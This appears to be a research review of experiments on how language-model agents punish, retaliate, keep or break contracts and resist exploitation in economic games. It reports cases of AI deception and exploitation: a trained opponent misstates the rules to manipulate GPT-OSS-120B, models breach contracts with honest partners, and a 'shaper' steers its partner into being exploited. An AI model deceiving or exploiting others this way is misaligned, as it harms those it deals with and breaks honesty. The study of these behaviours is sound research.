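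A post-trained model can withdraw cooperation after reading about past defections even if it predicts people poorly. It needs only a rule for choosing the next move, which it may have learned from reasoning or instruction training unrelated to revenge.

The two experiments also tested different models. Shapira and colleagues included some with around 70 billion parameters, while the largest in *Coopshift* had 8 billion. A larger base model might process the payoffs and its partners' moves well enough to retaliate in its own games.

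The small size of the models also limits how far *Coopshift*'s results apply to current assistants. *CoopEval* (2026) reports that recent models nearly always defect in social dilemmas when no mechanism, such as repetition or reputation, encourages cooperation. The small aligned models in *Coopshift* cooperated more than their SFT versions in several one-round games, but that gain may not hold for larger models with more training in reasoning.

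## Testing whether models pay to punish

A model that stops cooperating with a cheater may only be protecting itself. *Coopshift* found that post-trained models withdraw cooperation as the record grows, but none of its seven games lets a player pay to harm another.

A test of punishment has to let the model pay to punish. The clearest tests last one round, so the model can't use a fine to get better treatment later.

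### Four games and what punishment costs

Researchers use four main games, which differ in who was wronged and in what the punisher pays.

- In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. After a rejection, both get nothing. Rejecting an offer of 20 therefore costs the responder 20 points and the proposer 80.
- In second-party punishment, the punisher is the victim. In the version used by Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, two players start with 100 points and can each give the other 50, which doubles on arrival. The model learns that it gave and its partner didn't, so it has 50 points and its partner has 200. It can then pay 6 points to remove 30 from its partner.
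- In third-party punishment, the punisher is a bystander. In Li and Shirado's version, one participant gains 30 points by taking from another, who loses 50. The model can pay 6 points to cancel the taker's gain.
- In a public goods game with sanctions, players see what everyone put into the shared pot and can then fine each other. Each token spent usually removes three from the target.

Punishing someone who cheated you is retaliation. A bystander who punishes only offenders is enforcing a norm, because the bystander has no loss to avenge. Fining someone who cooperated is neither retaliation nor norm enforcement. All three kinds of punishment can occur in a single public goods game.

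### Punishing on a stranger's behalf

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave a third-party game to 1,017 people and four chat models. In each of 60 trials, one player divided 30 points with another and kept between 15 and 20. The observer had 10 points and could pay a price of 0 to 9 to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Every trial involved a new pair, so punishing couldn't improve anyone's later behaviour towards the observer. Each model played 1,017 times, each time with a prompt that gave the age, gender and psychological test scores of one of the people.

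All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. In a case where a person had a 50% chance of punishing, o3-mini would have a 92% chance and DeepSeek-R1 a 98% chance.

People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the price rose. The models mostly accepted a 15–15 split and punished a 16–14 split, but their behavior changed little as the split became more unequal than that. Punishment always removed everything the divider had, so a model that punished a 16–14 split destroyed 16 points because the divider had kept one more than an equal share.

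The equal splits serve as a control. A model that accepts them and punishes unequal ones is responding to unfairness rather than fining everyone, so the punishment looks like rigid norm enforcement. This is less clear for GPT-3.5, because it reported negative feelings even about equal splits.

Liu, Dai and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict each decision and measured how far the price moved its predictions towards or away from punishment. On their normalised scale, the average effect was −0.29 for people, −0.23 for o3-mini, −0.18 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.09 for DeepSeek-V3. For GPT-3.5 it was +0.14, meaning it punished more when punishing cost more. Even people had little at stake, since the highest price was less than a tenth of a yuan.

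*Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) reports similar results from another third-party game. GPT models punished very unfair splits more than people did, and DeepSeek-V3 often punished unfair splits whatever the price. But Qwen 2.5 rarely punished, so not all chat models are harsh towards unfair strangers.

*Outraged AI* mainly tested whether emotion drives punishment. Players rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt after seeing each split. When the split was unfair, worse feelings went with more punishment, and the correlation was much stronger in o3-mini (−0.73) and DeepSeek-R1 (−0.62) than in people (−0.19). A second experiment without the question about feelings showed that asking it made people more likely to punish and had a larger effect on every model except o3-mini.

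The experiment shows that asking models how a split makes them feel changes their choices. Liu, Dai and colleagues take this as causal evidence that something like emotion guides those choices. But a model that has written that a split makes it feel bad may also punish because that is the more consistent way to continue the text. Under either explanation, the high punishment rates in the first experiment are partly due to this question, which most other studies don't ask.

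### Reasoning models and their counterparts

Li and Shirado compared models that reason at length before answering with similar models that don't. They ran each game 100 times with each model. For the ultimatum game, they asked each model for the lowest offer out of 100 that it would accept, so a higher number means the model is more willing to punish.

| Model | Lowest acceptable offer (average) | Punished own cheater | Punished on another's behalf |
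|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 13% | 98% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 6.8 | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 7.6 | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.0 | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 21.9 | 79% | 100% |

In all three of these families, reasoning models did less to punish players who had cheated them, and Li and Shirado report the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The other two games gave mixed results. With reasoning, third-party punishment fell in the OpenAI and Gemini models but rose in DeepSeek and Claude. The lowest offer the models would accept also rose in DeepSeek and Claude, while the small falls in the other two families could be due to chance. Reasoning therefore seems to reduce retaliation, but it doesn't reliably reduce norm enforcement.

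Li and Shirado cite earlier research finding that people who punish in one of these games tend to punish in the others. GPT-4o doesn't fit that pattern, because it nearly always punished on a stranger's behalf but rarely on its own. However, the offences weren't equally bad, since the player who wronged the stranger took points, while the player who wronged GPT-4o only failed to give any.

In 90 of 100 trials, DeepSeek-V3 fined a partner for not giving, yet it refused to give when it played a one-round prisoner's dilemma itself in 97 of 100 trials. A model's own cooperation is evidently a poor guide to whether it will punish others for defecting.

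In Li and Shirado's design, the model never meets a partner who cooperated, so the results can't show whether it would have fined a cooperator too. Option A was also always the choice to punish or, in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, to cooperate. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A in 396 of 400 trials across these four games, which could reflect a tendency to pick the first option.

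The order of the options can have a large effect on a model's choices. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, swapped the order of the two moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and Qwen3-14B's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points.

### Refusing unfair offers

Bin Tareaf reports that people typically reject ultimatum offers below about a third of the total. The models Li and Shirado tested would accept much less, between 7 and 22 points out of 100 on average.

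GPT-4o accepts low offers but fines thieves, even though rejecting an offer of 10 destroys 9 of the proposer's points for each point given up and the third-party fine destroys only 5. The total number of points given up may matter more than this ratio, or GPT-4o may treat a low offer as a lesser offence than theft.

Rejection rates are hard to interpret when models play each other, because a responder can reject only the offers it gets. In published experiments, people offer 40% of the total on average and reject 16% of offers. If a model always offers half, a copy of it playing responder may never get an offer it would reject. Bin Tareaf therefore showed responders a fixed series of offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100, twenty times each.

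Responders also saw the series under a changed rule that gave them 40 points for rejecting. A responder who rejects an offer of 33 normally gives up 33 points, but under the changed rule, rejecting it earns 7 points more than accepting it. Any responder willing to reject that offer under the normal rule should therefore also reject it under the changed one.

Qwen2.5-14B rejected offers up to 33 under the normal rule but only up to 10 when rejecting earned it 40 points, which should have made it reject more. Its rejections under the normal rule are therefore weak evidence that it would sacrifice points to punish. Of the twelve models, only R1-Distill, the one trained to reason, responded correctly to the new payoff, rejecting offers up to 37 and accepting 40 or more.

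The mood a prompt describes can also change how often a model rejects offers. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that inducing sadness or disgust made a small Qwen3 model reject more unfair offers, as it does with people.

### Fines in public goods games

In human experiments, fines can raise low contributions in a public goods game. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses comparison figures in which people contributed 3.0 of their 20 tokens in the last round without fines and 15.2 with them.

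In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played a game of 15 rounds. In each round, every player chose to join a group with sanctions or one without, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. Members of the sanctioning group got another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took away three.

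The table compares the models with people in an experiment by Gürerk and co-workers. Free riders are players who contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Player | Average contribution | Free riders | Joined the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | Near 0% by the end | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 0.05 |
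| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 0.50 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 0.08 |
| o3-mini (low effort) | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 0.60 |
| o3-mini (medium effort) | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 0.88 |

People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that the models may not understand deterrence.

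But these ratios don't show that the models are reluctant to punish. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama had no free riders, so there was little to punish. In Li and Shirado's third-party game, which had a clear offence and no option to reward anyone, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 punished almost every offender. The ratios also don't show how often a model used either sanction.

Reasoning models had higher ratios on average than the others. This is weak evidence that reasoning makes models more punitive, because most of them also had more free riders to punish, and the results for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each.

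Bin Tareaf compared public goods games with and without fines, played by groups of four over ten rounds. The option to punish significantly lowered final contributions in four of the nine models with enough data, by as much as 53% of the endowment. Contributions fell more in models that spent more on fines, with a rank correlation of −0.84.

The fines may not have caused all of this. People's contributions usually decline without punishment, but most of these models' contributions rose even without fines, some so close to the maximum that fines could hardly have raised them further. Two Qwen3 models never bought a fine, but in the games without fines, all their copies had contributed exactly the same amount in the first and last rounds. If they did so here too, no copy stood out as an offender.

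### Fines for high contributors

Teo also recorded who received the fines. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes in ten-round games for four players. Each player could assign up to 10 punishment points to each of the others. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 tokens from the player punished.

In the table, a positive targeting figure means that players who contributed more received more punishment. The last column gives the correlation between the punishment a player received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next.

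| Model size | Change in final contribution with fines | Targeting, all rounds | Targeting, round 1 | Received and then dealt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5B | −2.20 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3B | −2.32 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7B | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14B | −2.18 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| 32B | −0.51 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

Three of the six models punished high contributors more than low ones. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave players about 6 more punishment points, on average, for every 10 additional tokens they contributed. Only the largest model clearly punished low contributors more.

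Some people also punish cooperators, more so in some societies than in others. The usual explanation is that free riders who have been fined take revenge on the high contributors they suspect of fining them. Teo argues that the models' fines can't be revenge, because the punishment a model received barely predicted the punishment it dealt. The models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters also targeted high contributors in the first round, before anyone had been fined.

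The first-round result is good evidence against revenge in those two models, but the correlations are much weaker evidence. The punishment prompt that Teo prints lists everyone's contributions in the current round but doesn't mention earlier fines, so the models couldn't have retaliated unless they had another way to learn about those fines. Teo's software also counted unreadable answers as zero punishment, which tends to pull a correlation towards zero.

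Besides spite, the prompt's use of numbers might explain why models punish high contributors. The prompt shows contributions as numbers from 0 to 20 and asks for fines from 0 to 10, so a small model might give larger fines to members with larger numbers beside their names. Teo could test this by describing contributions in words. The targeting of high contributors also changed with the wording of the prompt, and Teo presents it as a secondary finding that needs replication.

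### No punishment test compares training stages

None of these experiments compares punishment by a base model with punishment by its post-trained version. GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, which *Outraged AI* calls "foundation models", are both post-trained chat models. Teo tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 and found that the tuned versions made higher opening contributions, but reports no such comparison for punishment.

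The claim that alignment makes models reluctant to punish has therefore not been tested in isolation. Most of the chat models in the third-party games punished readily, so post-training doesn't eliminate costly punishment. It could still have lowered or raised the level of punishment relative to the base models.

Comparing reasoning with non-reasoning models doesn't test the claim either. Both are post-trained, and a reasoning model has usually had further reinforcement learning. Li and Shirado switched extended thinking on and off in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the difference can't come from training. They also had GPT-4o reason step by step in a public goods game, which cut the share of trials in which it contributed from 96% to 33%, but they didn't repeat this with punishment.

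Li and Shirado suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback explains why models without reasoning are so generous. This is plausible but untested, and its implications for punishment are unclear. Raters might dislike a model that retaliates for itself but approve of one that fines a thief. Preference tuning would then reduce retaliation and increase norm enforcement. That would fit GPT-4o's behaviour, but the difference between the two offences could also explain it.

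The closest comparison of base and post-trained models is in bargaining, where Shapira and colleagues found that base models predicted which offers people refuse better than post-trained models did. Many of these refusals may just be haggling. But both players get nothing if they run out of rounds, so refusing an offer in the last permitted round is the same as rejecting one in the ultimatum game. Scoring last-round refusals separately would show whether post-training makes models worse at predicting costly punishment, though not whether it makes them punish less themselves.

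A direct test would ask the base, SFT and preference-tuned versions of one model whether they would pay to fine another player. That player would have cheated in half the prompts and cooperated in the rest, and the order of the options would vary. If preference tuning makes models reluctant to punish, the preference-tuned version should be less likely than the SFT version to fine a cheater, and this drop should be larger than any drop in fining cooperators.

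## Testing whether cooperative models can be exploited, and training them to resist

GPT-4o rarely fined a player who had cheated it, but that alone doesn't make it exploitable, because an opponent might still earn more by cooperating with it. Testing for exploitability requires playing the model against opponents that defect on purpose and recording what both sides earn.

An opponent that always defects shows whether the model ever stops cooperating. One that defects occasionally, or changes strategy partway through, shows whether the model can stop cooperating and later resume. An opponent that trains against the model can find weaknesses that nobody thought to test for, including in how the model handles messages.

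### A tournament against 240 strategies

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) entered language models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. Games either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round, and each pair of players met 20 times. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models did at least as well as the best classical strategies, with an average advantage of 12.6 wins per round, and were cooperative, quick to retaliate and generous.

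Wins are a poor measure of any of these qualities. A player outscores its opponent only in rounds where it defects and the opponent cooperates, so it wins a game by doing this more often than the opponent does. Tit-for-tat never wins a game, and a model that wins many is probably exploiting cooperative opponents.

In the more useful part of the experiment, Singh and colleagues replaced one opponent with another mid-game. When a defecting opponent replaced a cooperative one, the models' cooperation fell by about 20% and then slowly rose again. Cooperating again was a mistake if the new opponent kept defecting, though the paper describes this pattern as adaptation. Across all the switches tested, the best model cooperated in 66.8% of rounds afterwards. At that rate, a partner who always defected would average 3.67 points a round, more than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

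That figure pools switches towards cooperation with switches towards defection, so it doesn't show that the model was exploitable. The paper also has errors that make its numbers hard to trust. Its introduction describes the models as slower than people to adapt, but its results table shows them adapting faster (3.7 rounds compared with 5.4). Only ten people took part. The same table gives the model an average payoff of 4.25 against fixed opponents while it cooperated 81.4% of the time. With these payoffs, a player who cooperates that often can average at most 3.37 points a round. The tournament therefore can't show whether the models were forgiving or exploitable.

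### Frontier models that keep or break contracts

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, August 2026) is a better-documented test. It had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol carry out supply contracts. In the main version, a customer and a caterer take weekly turns for 11 weeks, with the customer paying in instalments and the caterer delivering meals. Nothing enforces the contract, so the customer can withhold a payment and the caterer can skip a delivery.

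The models played both roles under 180 prepared contracts, which varied in how easy they were to fulfil and in what they allowed when something went wrong. Their partners were programs, including a conditional partner, which kept to the contract until the model broke it and then stopped for good, and an exploiter, which never paid or delivered anything. There were 4,860 games, including those between programs.

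The models responded to the exploiter with a breach of their own in 89.5% to 100% of the relevant games. A game counts toward this rate if the model breached even once, however long it took, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean strong resistance. The payoffs show how much the models lost by waiting. The table gives the results for models acting as suppliers, with a conditional program for comparison.

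| Supplier | Broke the contract first with a conditional customer | Profit from that customer | Loss to a customer who never paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | 53.9 | 19.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | 40.7 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | 54.7 | 0 |
| Conditional program | 2.8% | 49.0 | 0 |

All three models eventually stopped supplying the customer who never paid. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped at once, while Claude lost about 40% as much as the conditional program earned from an honest customer. Some of the breaches may not have been retaliation, because a supplier with little capital and no income may be unable to buy ingredients.

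Claude was slow to retaliate, but it was also the supplier most likely to cheat a customer who had kept to the contract, so its slowness wasn't a sign of a generous disposition. In one example from Sajja and colleagues, it delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, then deliberately stopped.

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of its games with the conditional supplier, typically by withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods. The supplier then had nothing left to withhold, so this is the same last-round defection that GPT-5 showed in games of exactly ten rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol kept to the contract in 83% of turns, about the rate expected if it missed one payment in six. Defecting raised its average earnings to 366, compared with 344 for the conditional program in the same role.

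The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so difficulty doesn't explain the breaches. The prompt's instruction to maximise their own utility probably explains more. When Sajja and colleagues added an instruction not to defect first, or told the models that they would deal with the same partner again, defection fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The models' earnings also fell, and as suppliers they then did substantially worse than the conditional program.

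Apart from the delays, these models weren't exploitable in the ordinary sense, and with cooperative partners they were more often the exploiters. We don't know whether they were forgiving, because neither program ever cheated once and then went back to the contract.

### A small model that learned to cheat a larger one

The programs in the contract study followed fixed rules. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) instead trained an opponent, Qwen2.5-7B, to look for weaknesses in GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI set to low reasoning effort. Qwen2.5-7B has about a seventeenth as many parameters as GPT-OSS-120B.

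They played a negotiation game called Trust-and-Split for ten rounds. Each round has ten coins, and each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message and then requests a number of coins. If the requests total more than ten, the players share the coins in proportion to their requests. Both players' hands and requests then become public.

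The players do best jointly if they are honest about their hands and give every coin to the winner. The winner then gets 100 points and the loser none, and since both are equally likely to win, each averages 50. If both always ask for every coin, they get five each, worth 50 points to the winner and 5 to the loser, for an average of 27.5.

Qwen trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with its own points as the reward, while GPT-OSS-120B stayed fixed. Averaged over three runs, Qwen began to outscore GPT-OSS-120B after about 50 training steps, and the gap then widened. One of its tactics was to misstate the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that GPT-OSS-120B should therefore ask for less. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In the printed example, its reasoning covered the arithmetic but not whether the claim was true.

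Suppose GPT-OSS-120B holds rock, acts on Qwen's lie and requests no coins. Qwen takes all ten, which are worth 10 points to Qwen but would have been worth 100 to GPT-OSS-120B. If GPT-OSS-120B had ignored the message and requested all ten, it would have received 50 points and Qwen 5. Qwen therefore gains 5 points by lying, and GPT-OSS-120B loses 50.

GPT-OSS-120B was clearly exploitable here, but largely through persuasion, which is different from failing to respond to visible defection. A model can retaliate against every defection it recognises and still lose to a partner who convinces it that nothing is wrong. The two weaknesses overlap in this game because both hands were revealed at the end of each round, so GPT-OSS-120B could have stopped trusting Qwen then. Training the same adversary in a game without messages would show how much of the damage depended on the lies.

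A model that isn't cooperative in simple games can evidently still fall for a false claim in a negotiation. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in Affonso's tests. Yet when Piche and colleagues repeated their GPT-OSS-120B attack on it, also at low reasoning effort, a trained opponent began to exploit it after about 150 steps, in a single run. They call GPT-OSS-120B "too cooperative", but the GPT-5 Nano result makes this a less convincing explanation for why the attack worked.

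The attack also doesn't show that preference tuning made either model vulnerable, because Piche and colleagues didn't attack an earlier checkpoint of either. A base model might be just as easy to mislead.

### How Advantage Alignment trains a model to reciprocate

Reinforcement learning can also produce the greedy opponents that a model needs to defend itself against. Piche and colleagues first had copies of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models play each other, rewarding each copy only for its own points. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's score started above the mutual-defection payoff and fell to it during training. In two negotiation games, every model ended up asking for everything.

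To avoid this, they adapted a method from an earlier paper, *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, which makes mutually beneficial moves more likely when the interaction so far has gone well. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model plays many ten-round games against its current self or, about half the time, against an earlier version of itself. The earlier versions stop it from adapting only to its latest habits.
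2. For each move, the software calculates each player's *advantage*, meaning how many points the player went on to earn compared with its average in other games that began with the same random deal.
3. It combines the two players' advantages into one score for the move.
4. It adjusts the model to make moves with positive scores more likely and moves with negative scores less likely.

The third step is the new part. Ordinary reinforcement learning would use only the model's own advantage, *A*₁. Advantage Alignment gives the move in round *t* the score

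*A*₁(*t*) + βγ *A*₂(*t*) × [γ*A*₁(*t* − 1) + γ²*A*₁(*t* − 2) + …],

where *A*₂ is the partner's advantage, β sets how much the extra term matters, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes older rounds count for less. The bracket is positive if the model has recently done well and negative if it has done badly.

This example uses Piche and colleagues' values for the prisoner's dilemma, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and assumes that only one round has passed. Cooperating now has an invented advantage of −1 for the model and +3 for its partner, and defecting has an invented advantage of +1 for the model and −3 for its partner. Ordinary reinforcement learning would favour defecting whatever had happened before. The next table shows the scores under Advantage Alignment.

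| Move | Last round went well (advantage +2) | Last round went badly (advantage −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 + 0.81 × 3 = +1.43 | −1 − 0.81 × 3 = −3.43 |
| Defect | +1 − 0.81 × 3 = −1.43 | +1 + 0.81 × 3 = +3.43 |

The model therefore learns to help a partner after being treated well and to harm one after being treated badly. Because older rounds count for less, a partner who starts cooperating again can soon make the bracket positive, so the model can forgive. The software needs both players' points to calculate these scores only during training. Afterwards, the model sees just the history of the game, like any other player.

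### Testing the trained agent

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way eight times in each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the resulting agents cooperated with each other and with a partner that always cooperated. Against a partner that always defected, they lost the first round and then defected.

The negotiation games give more evidence about exploitability. Besides Trust-and-Split, they include Split No-Comm, in which players divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages, and each knows how much the other values the items. The next table shows results for the cooperator and the Advantage Alignment agent, each playing against a cooperative opponent and a greedy one.

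| Game | Agent | A cooperative opponent earns | A greedy opponent earns | The agent earns from the greedy opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split No-Comm | Unconditional cooperator | About 128 | 141.7 | 68.3 |
| Split No-Comm | Advantage Alignment | 102.7 | 86.5 | 82.0 |
| Trust-and-Split | Trained cooperator | 49.9 | 50.6 | 17.5 |
| Trust-and-Split | Advantage Alignment | 37.1 | 30.0 | 26.2 |

Greed benefits an opponent facing the cooperators but hurts one facing the Advantage Alignment agents. These agents therefore resist exploitation in both games, by the definition of exploitability used so far.

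The Trust-and-Split results also show why both sides' payoffs matter, since a partner can gain little from cheating and still do a lot of harm. A greedy opponent earned only 0.7 points more than a cooperative one, so the trained cooperator was barely exploitable if exploitability is defined by the opponent's gain. But the cooperator's own earnings fell from 49.9 to 17.5.

The agents did not always deal fairly with cooperators. In Trust-and-Split, they averaged 44.9 points and left the cooperator 37.1, but these averages include two failed runs, out of eight, that produced greedy agents. If those two treated cooperators as other greedy agents did, the remaining six averaged about 43 points and left their partners about 44. The failed runs could therefore account for all the apparent exploitation in that game. In Split No-Comm, the same adjustment leaves the successful agents with about 131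 points and their partners with about 114, so these agents probably did take advantage of partners who never objected.

They also forgave. In one printed game of Trust-and-Split, the agent answered its partner's greedy request with one of its own in round 7. After its partner went back to cooperating, the agent did too, by round 9. Telling an untrained Qwen to play tit-for-tat gave similar behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in the negotiation games, where it is less obvious what counts as a defection.

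Finally, Piche and colleagues trained a new adversary against the fixed agents, as they had against GPT-OSS-120B. The adversary couldn't get ahead and learned to cooperate, because cooperation earned it the most. This is good evidence that the agents' reciprocity holds up against an opponent that searches for weaknesses. The comparison with GPT-OSS-120B is less fair, because that model had never trained on these games.

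The method also isn't reliable yet. When Piche and colleagues tried it on Olmo 3 7B in Trust-and-Split, using the settings they chose for Qwen, all three runs broke down and the model began producing malformed text. Still, the agents they trained successfully passed a test against hostile opponents, and the forward-looking Mistral model was never given that test.

An opponent can also exploit a model that keeps learning while it plays by influencing what it learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained pairs of small Gemma 2 models on the prisoner's dilemma in games of 20 rounds. When both models updated after every game, they ended in mutual defection at 1 point a round. The researchers then had one model, the "shaper", update only after its partner had updated five times, and rewarded it for its total points over that period. The shaper could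 then learn which moves changed its partner's later behaviour, and it steered the partner into a strategy it could exploit. Most deployed models don't update between rounds, so this applies mainly to models trained together.

### Rewards that make a model reciprocal or exploitable

These training experiments are stronger evidence about causes than comparisons between finished models, because the model before training serves as the control. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* is especially useful because it applies different rewards to the same starting model. In it, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B to play the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat. Defecting against a cooperator earned 4 points instead of the usual 5. They trained each version for 1,000 episodes, in five separate runs.

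The model learned to defect when its reward was its own points. A second version, which the researchers call deontological, lost 3 points whenever it defected against a partner who had just cooperated, and nothing otherwise. It almost never broke this rule, and in later tests it mostly defected after its partner defected. It had learned to reciprocate, even though its reward was the same whether it retaliated or forgave.

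A third version, the utilitarian one, was rewarded with the sum of both players' points. It cooperated almost every time, whatever its partner had done. Within a single round, unconditional cooperation is the best response to this reward. The two players together get 6 points if both cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating always adds 2 points to the total. Tennant and colleagues suggest instead that the model may have overlearned cooperation or been unable to take its partner's last move into account.

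The utilitarian version is exploitable rather than forgiving. A partner earns 4 points a round by always defecting against it, compared with 3 by cooperating. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reviews earlier work in which ethical constraints encouraged cooperation but could also leave models open to exploitation by self-interested partners.

Training could also reverse an earlier tendency. When Tennant and colleagues trained a model for 500 episodes with a reward for selfish play and then for another 500 with one of the moral rewards, it played much like a model trained only with that moral reward.

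It is less clear how general these lessons were. The models behaved similarly in four other matrix games with new labels for the moves, but *MoralReason* (2025) argues that the training and test games are too alike to prove much. The utilitarian version may also have seemed to cooperate everywhere because it had learned to pick the lower-numbered label. Cooperation was "action1" in training and "action3" in the tests, while defection was "action2" and "action4". When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two training labels, the models' behaviour did change.

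After Jiao and colleagues rewarded a model for exploiting a cooperative partner, it divided money more selfishly and gave more individualistic answers on a test of how people weigh their own payoffs against others'. They also gave it a questionnaire on narcissism and rivalry. Narrow training on a game can therefore shift behaviour outside it, but the experiment doesn't show what happens to retaliation. A model that learns to defect against cooperators becomes less exploitable, but for the same reason that a strategy of always defecting can't be exploited.

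Supervised fine-tuning can have equally large effects. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) used a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on 400 worked examples for each of two characters. The "rational" character maximises its own points. The "moral" character gives equal weight to its own points and to what it would earn if the other player behaved as it does.

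| Second player | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection |
|---|---|---|
| People | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, rational fine-tuning | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, moral fine-tuning | 89% | 6% |

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o was far more cooperative than people, but it was no easier to exploit by open defection. Fine-tuning changed how it treated cooperators but had little effect on how it treated defectors. However, its response to defection depends on the wording of the prompt. Lu and colleagues report that GPT-4o kept cooperating after a defection when they gave it the exact instructions the human participants had received.

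### Why rating single answers could matter

None of these experiments used the kind of ratings developers collect for preference tuning, so they show that training can make a model reciprocal, selfish or exploitable, but not which of these preference tuning does. They do suggest one way preference tuning could go wrong. Garcia Segura and colleagues point out that RLHF and DPO usually treat each answer as a separate episode with an immediate reward. Retaliation often helps only later, when the partner goes back to cooperating, and a reward for a single answer can't reflect that later benefit.

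The selfish model that Tennant and colleagues trained may illustrate the problem. It learned to defect against tit-for-tat, although in a long game defecting earns about 1 point a round and steady cooperation would have earned 3. Tennant and colleagues used a software library whose default version, according to Garcia Segura and colleagues, rewards only single steps. Such training would teach a model that defecting earns more now, but not that tit-for-tat will retaliate in the next round.

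Human raters who see one answer at a time could make the opposite mistake by favoring a gentle reply when a partner defects, because they don't see the partner exploit it over the next ten rounds. If ordinary preference tuning strongly encouraged this gentleness, finished models should give in to open defection, but the three models in the contract study mostly didn't. Those models may have learned to retaliate from other training, such as reinforcement learning on long tasks, or preference tuning may never have weakened their tendency to retaliate.

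## Testing selfish, competitive and vengeful personas

Training a model to reciprocate takes many games, but one sentence in a prompt can change how it plays. Selfish, competitive and vengeful players all defect, but for different reasons, so a model that defects more when given a ruthless persona has not necessarily become vindictive.

### Telling the three characters apart

A selfish player cares only about its own points. It should defect when its partner can't or won't retaliate, and cooperate in a long game with a partner that will retaliate.

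A competitive player wants to finish ahead of its partner, so it should defect in every round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting improves its lead by 5 points whatever the partner does. If the partner cooperates, defecting puts the player 5 points ahead instead of level, and if the partner defects, it keeps the player level instead of 5 points behind. Retaliation doesn't deter a competitive player, because a player who always defects can never fall behind.

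A vengeful player responds to being wronged, even at a cost to itself. Until then it may cooperate as readily as anyone.

A retaliation score helps to separate these personas. It is how often a player defects after its partner defected, minus how often it defects after its partner cooperated, with the player's own last move the same in both cases. Grim trigger scores 100 percentage points when its own last move was cooperation, while the strategies "always defect" and "always cooperate" both score zero. So a persona that makes a model defect in every round has not made it vengeful.

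A high retaliation score doesn't prove that a player is vengeful, because a selfish player may play tit-for-tat to protect its future points. Letting each player give up 1 point after the last round to take 3 from the other would help separate the two motives, since a selfish player would then have no future points to protect.

| Character | Retaliation score in a long game | Fines a defector at the end | Fines a cooperator at the end |
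|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Anywhere from zero to high, depending on the partner | No | No |
| Competitive | Zero | Yes | Yes |
| Vengeful | High | Yes | No |

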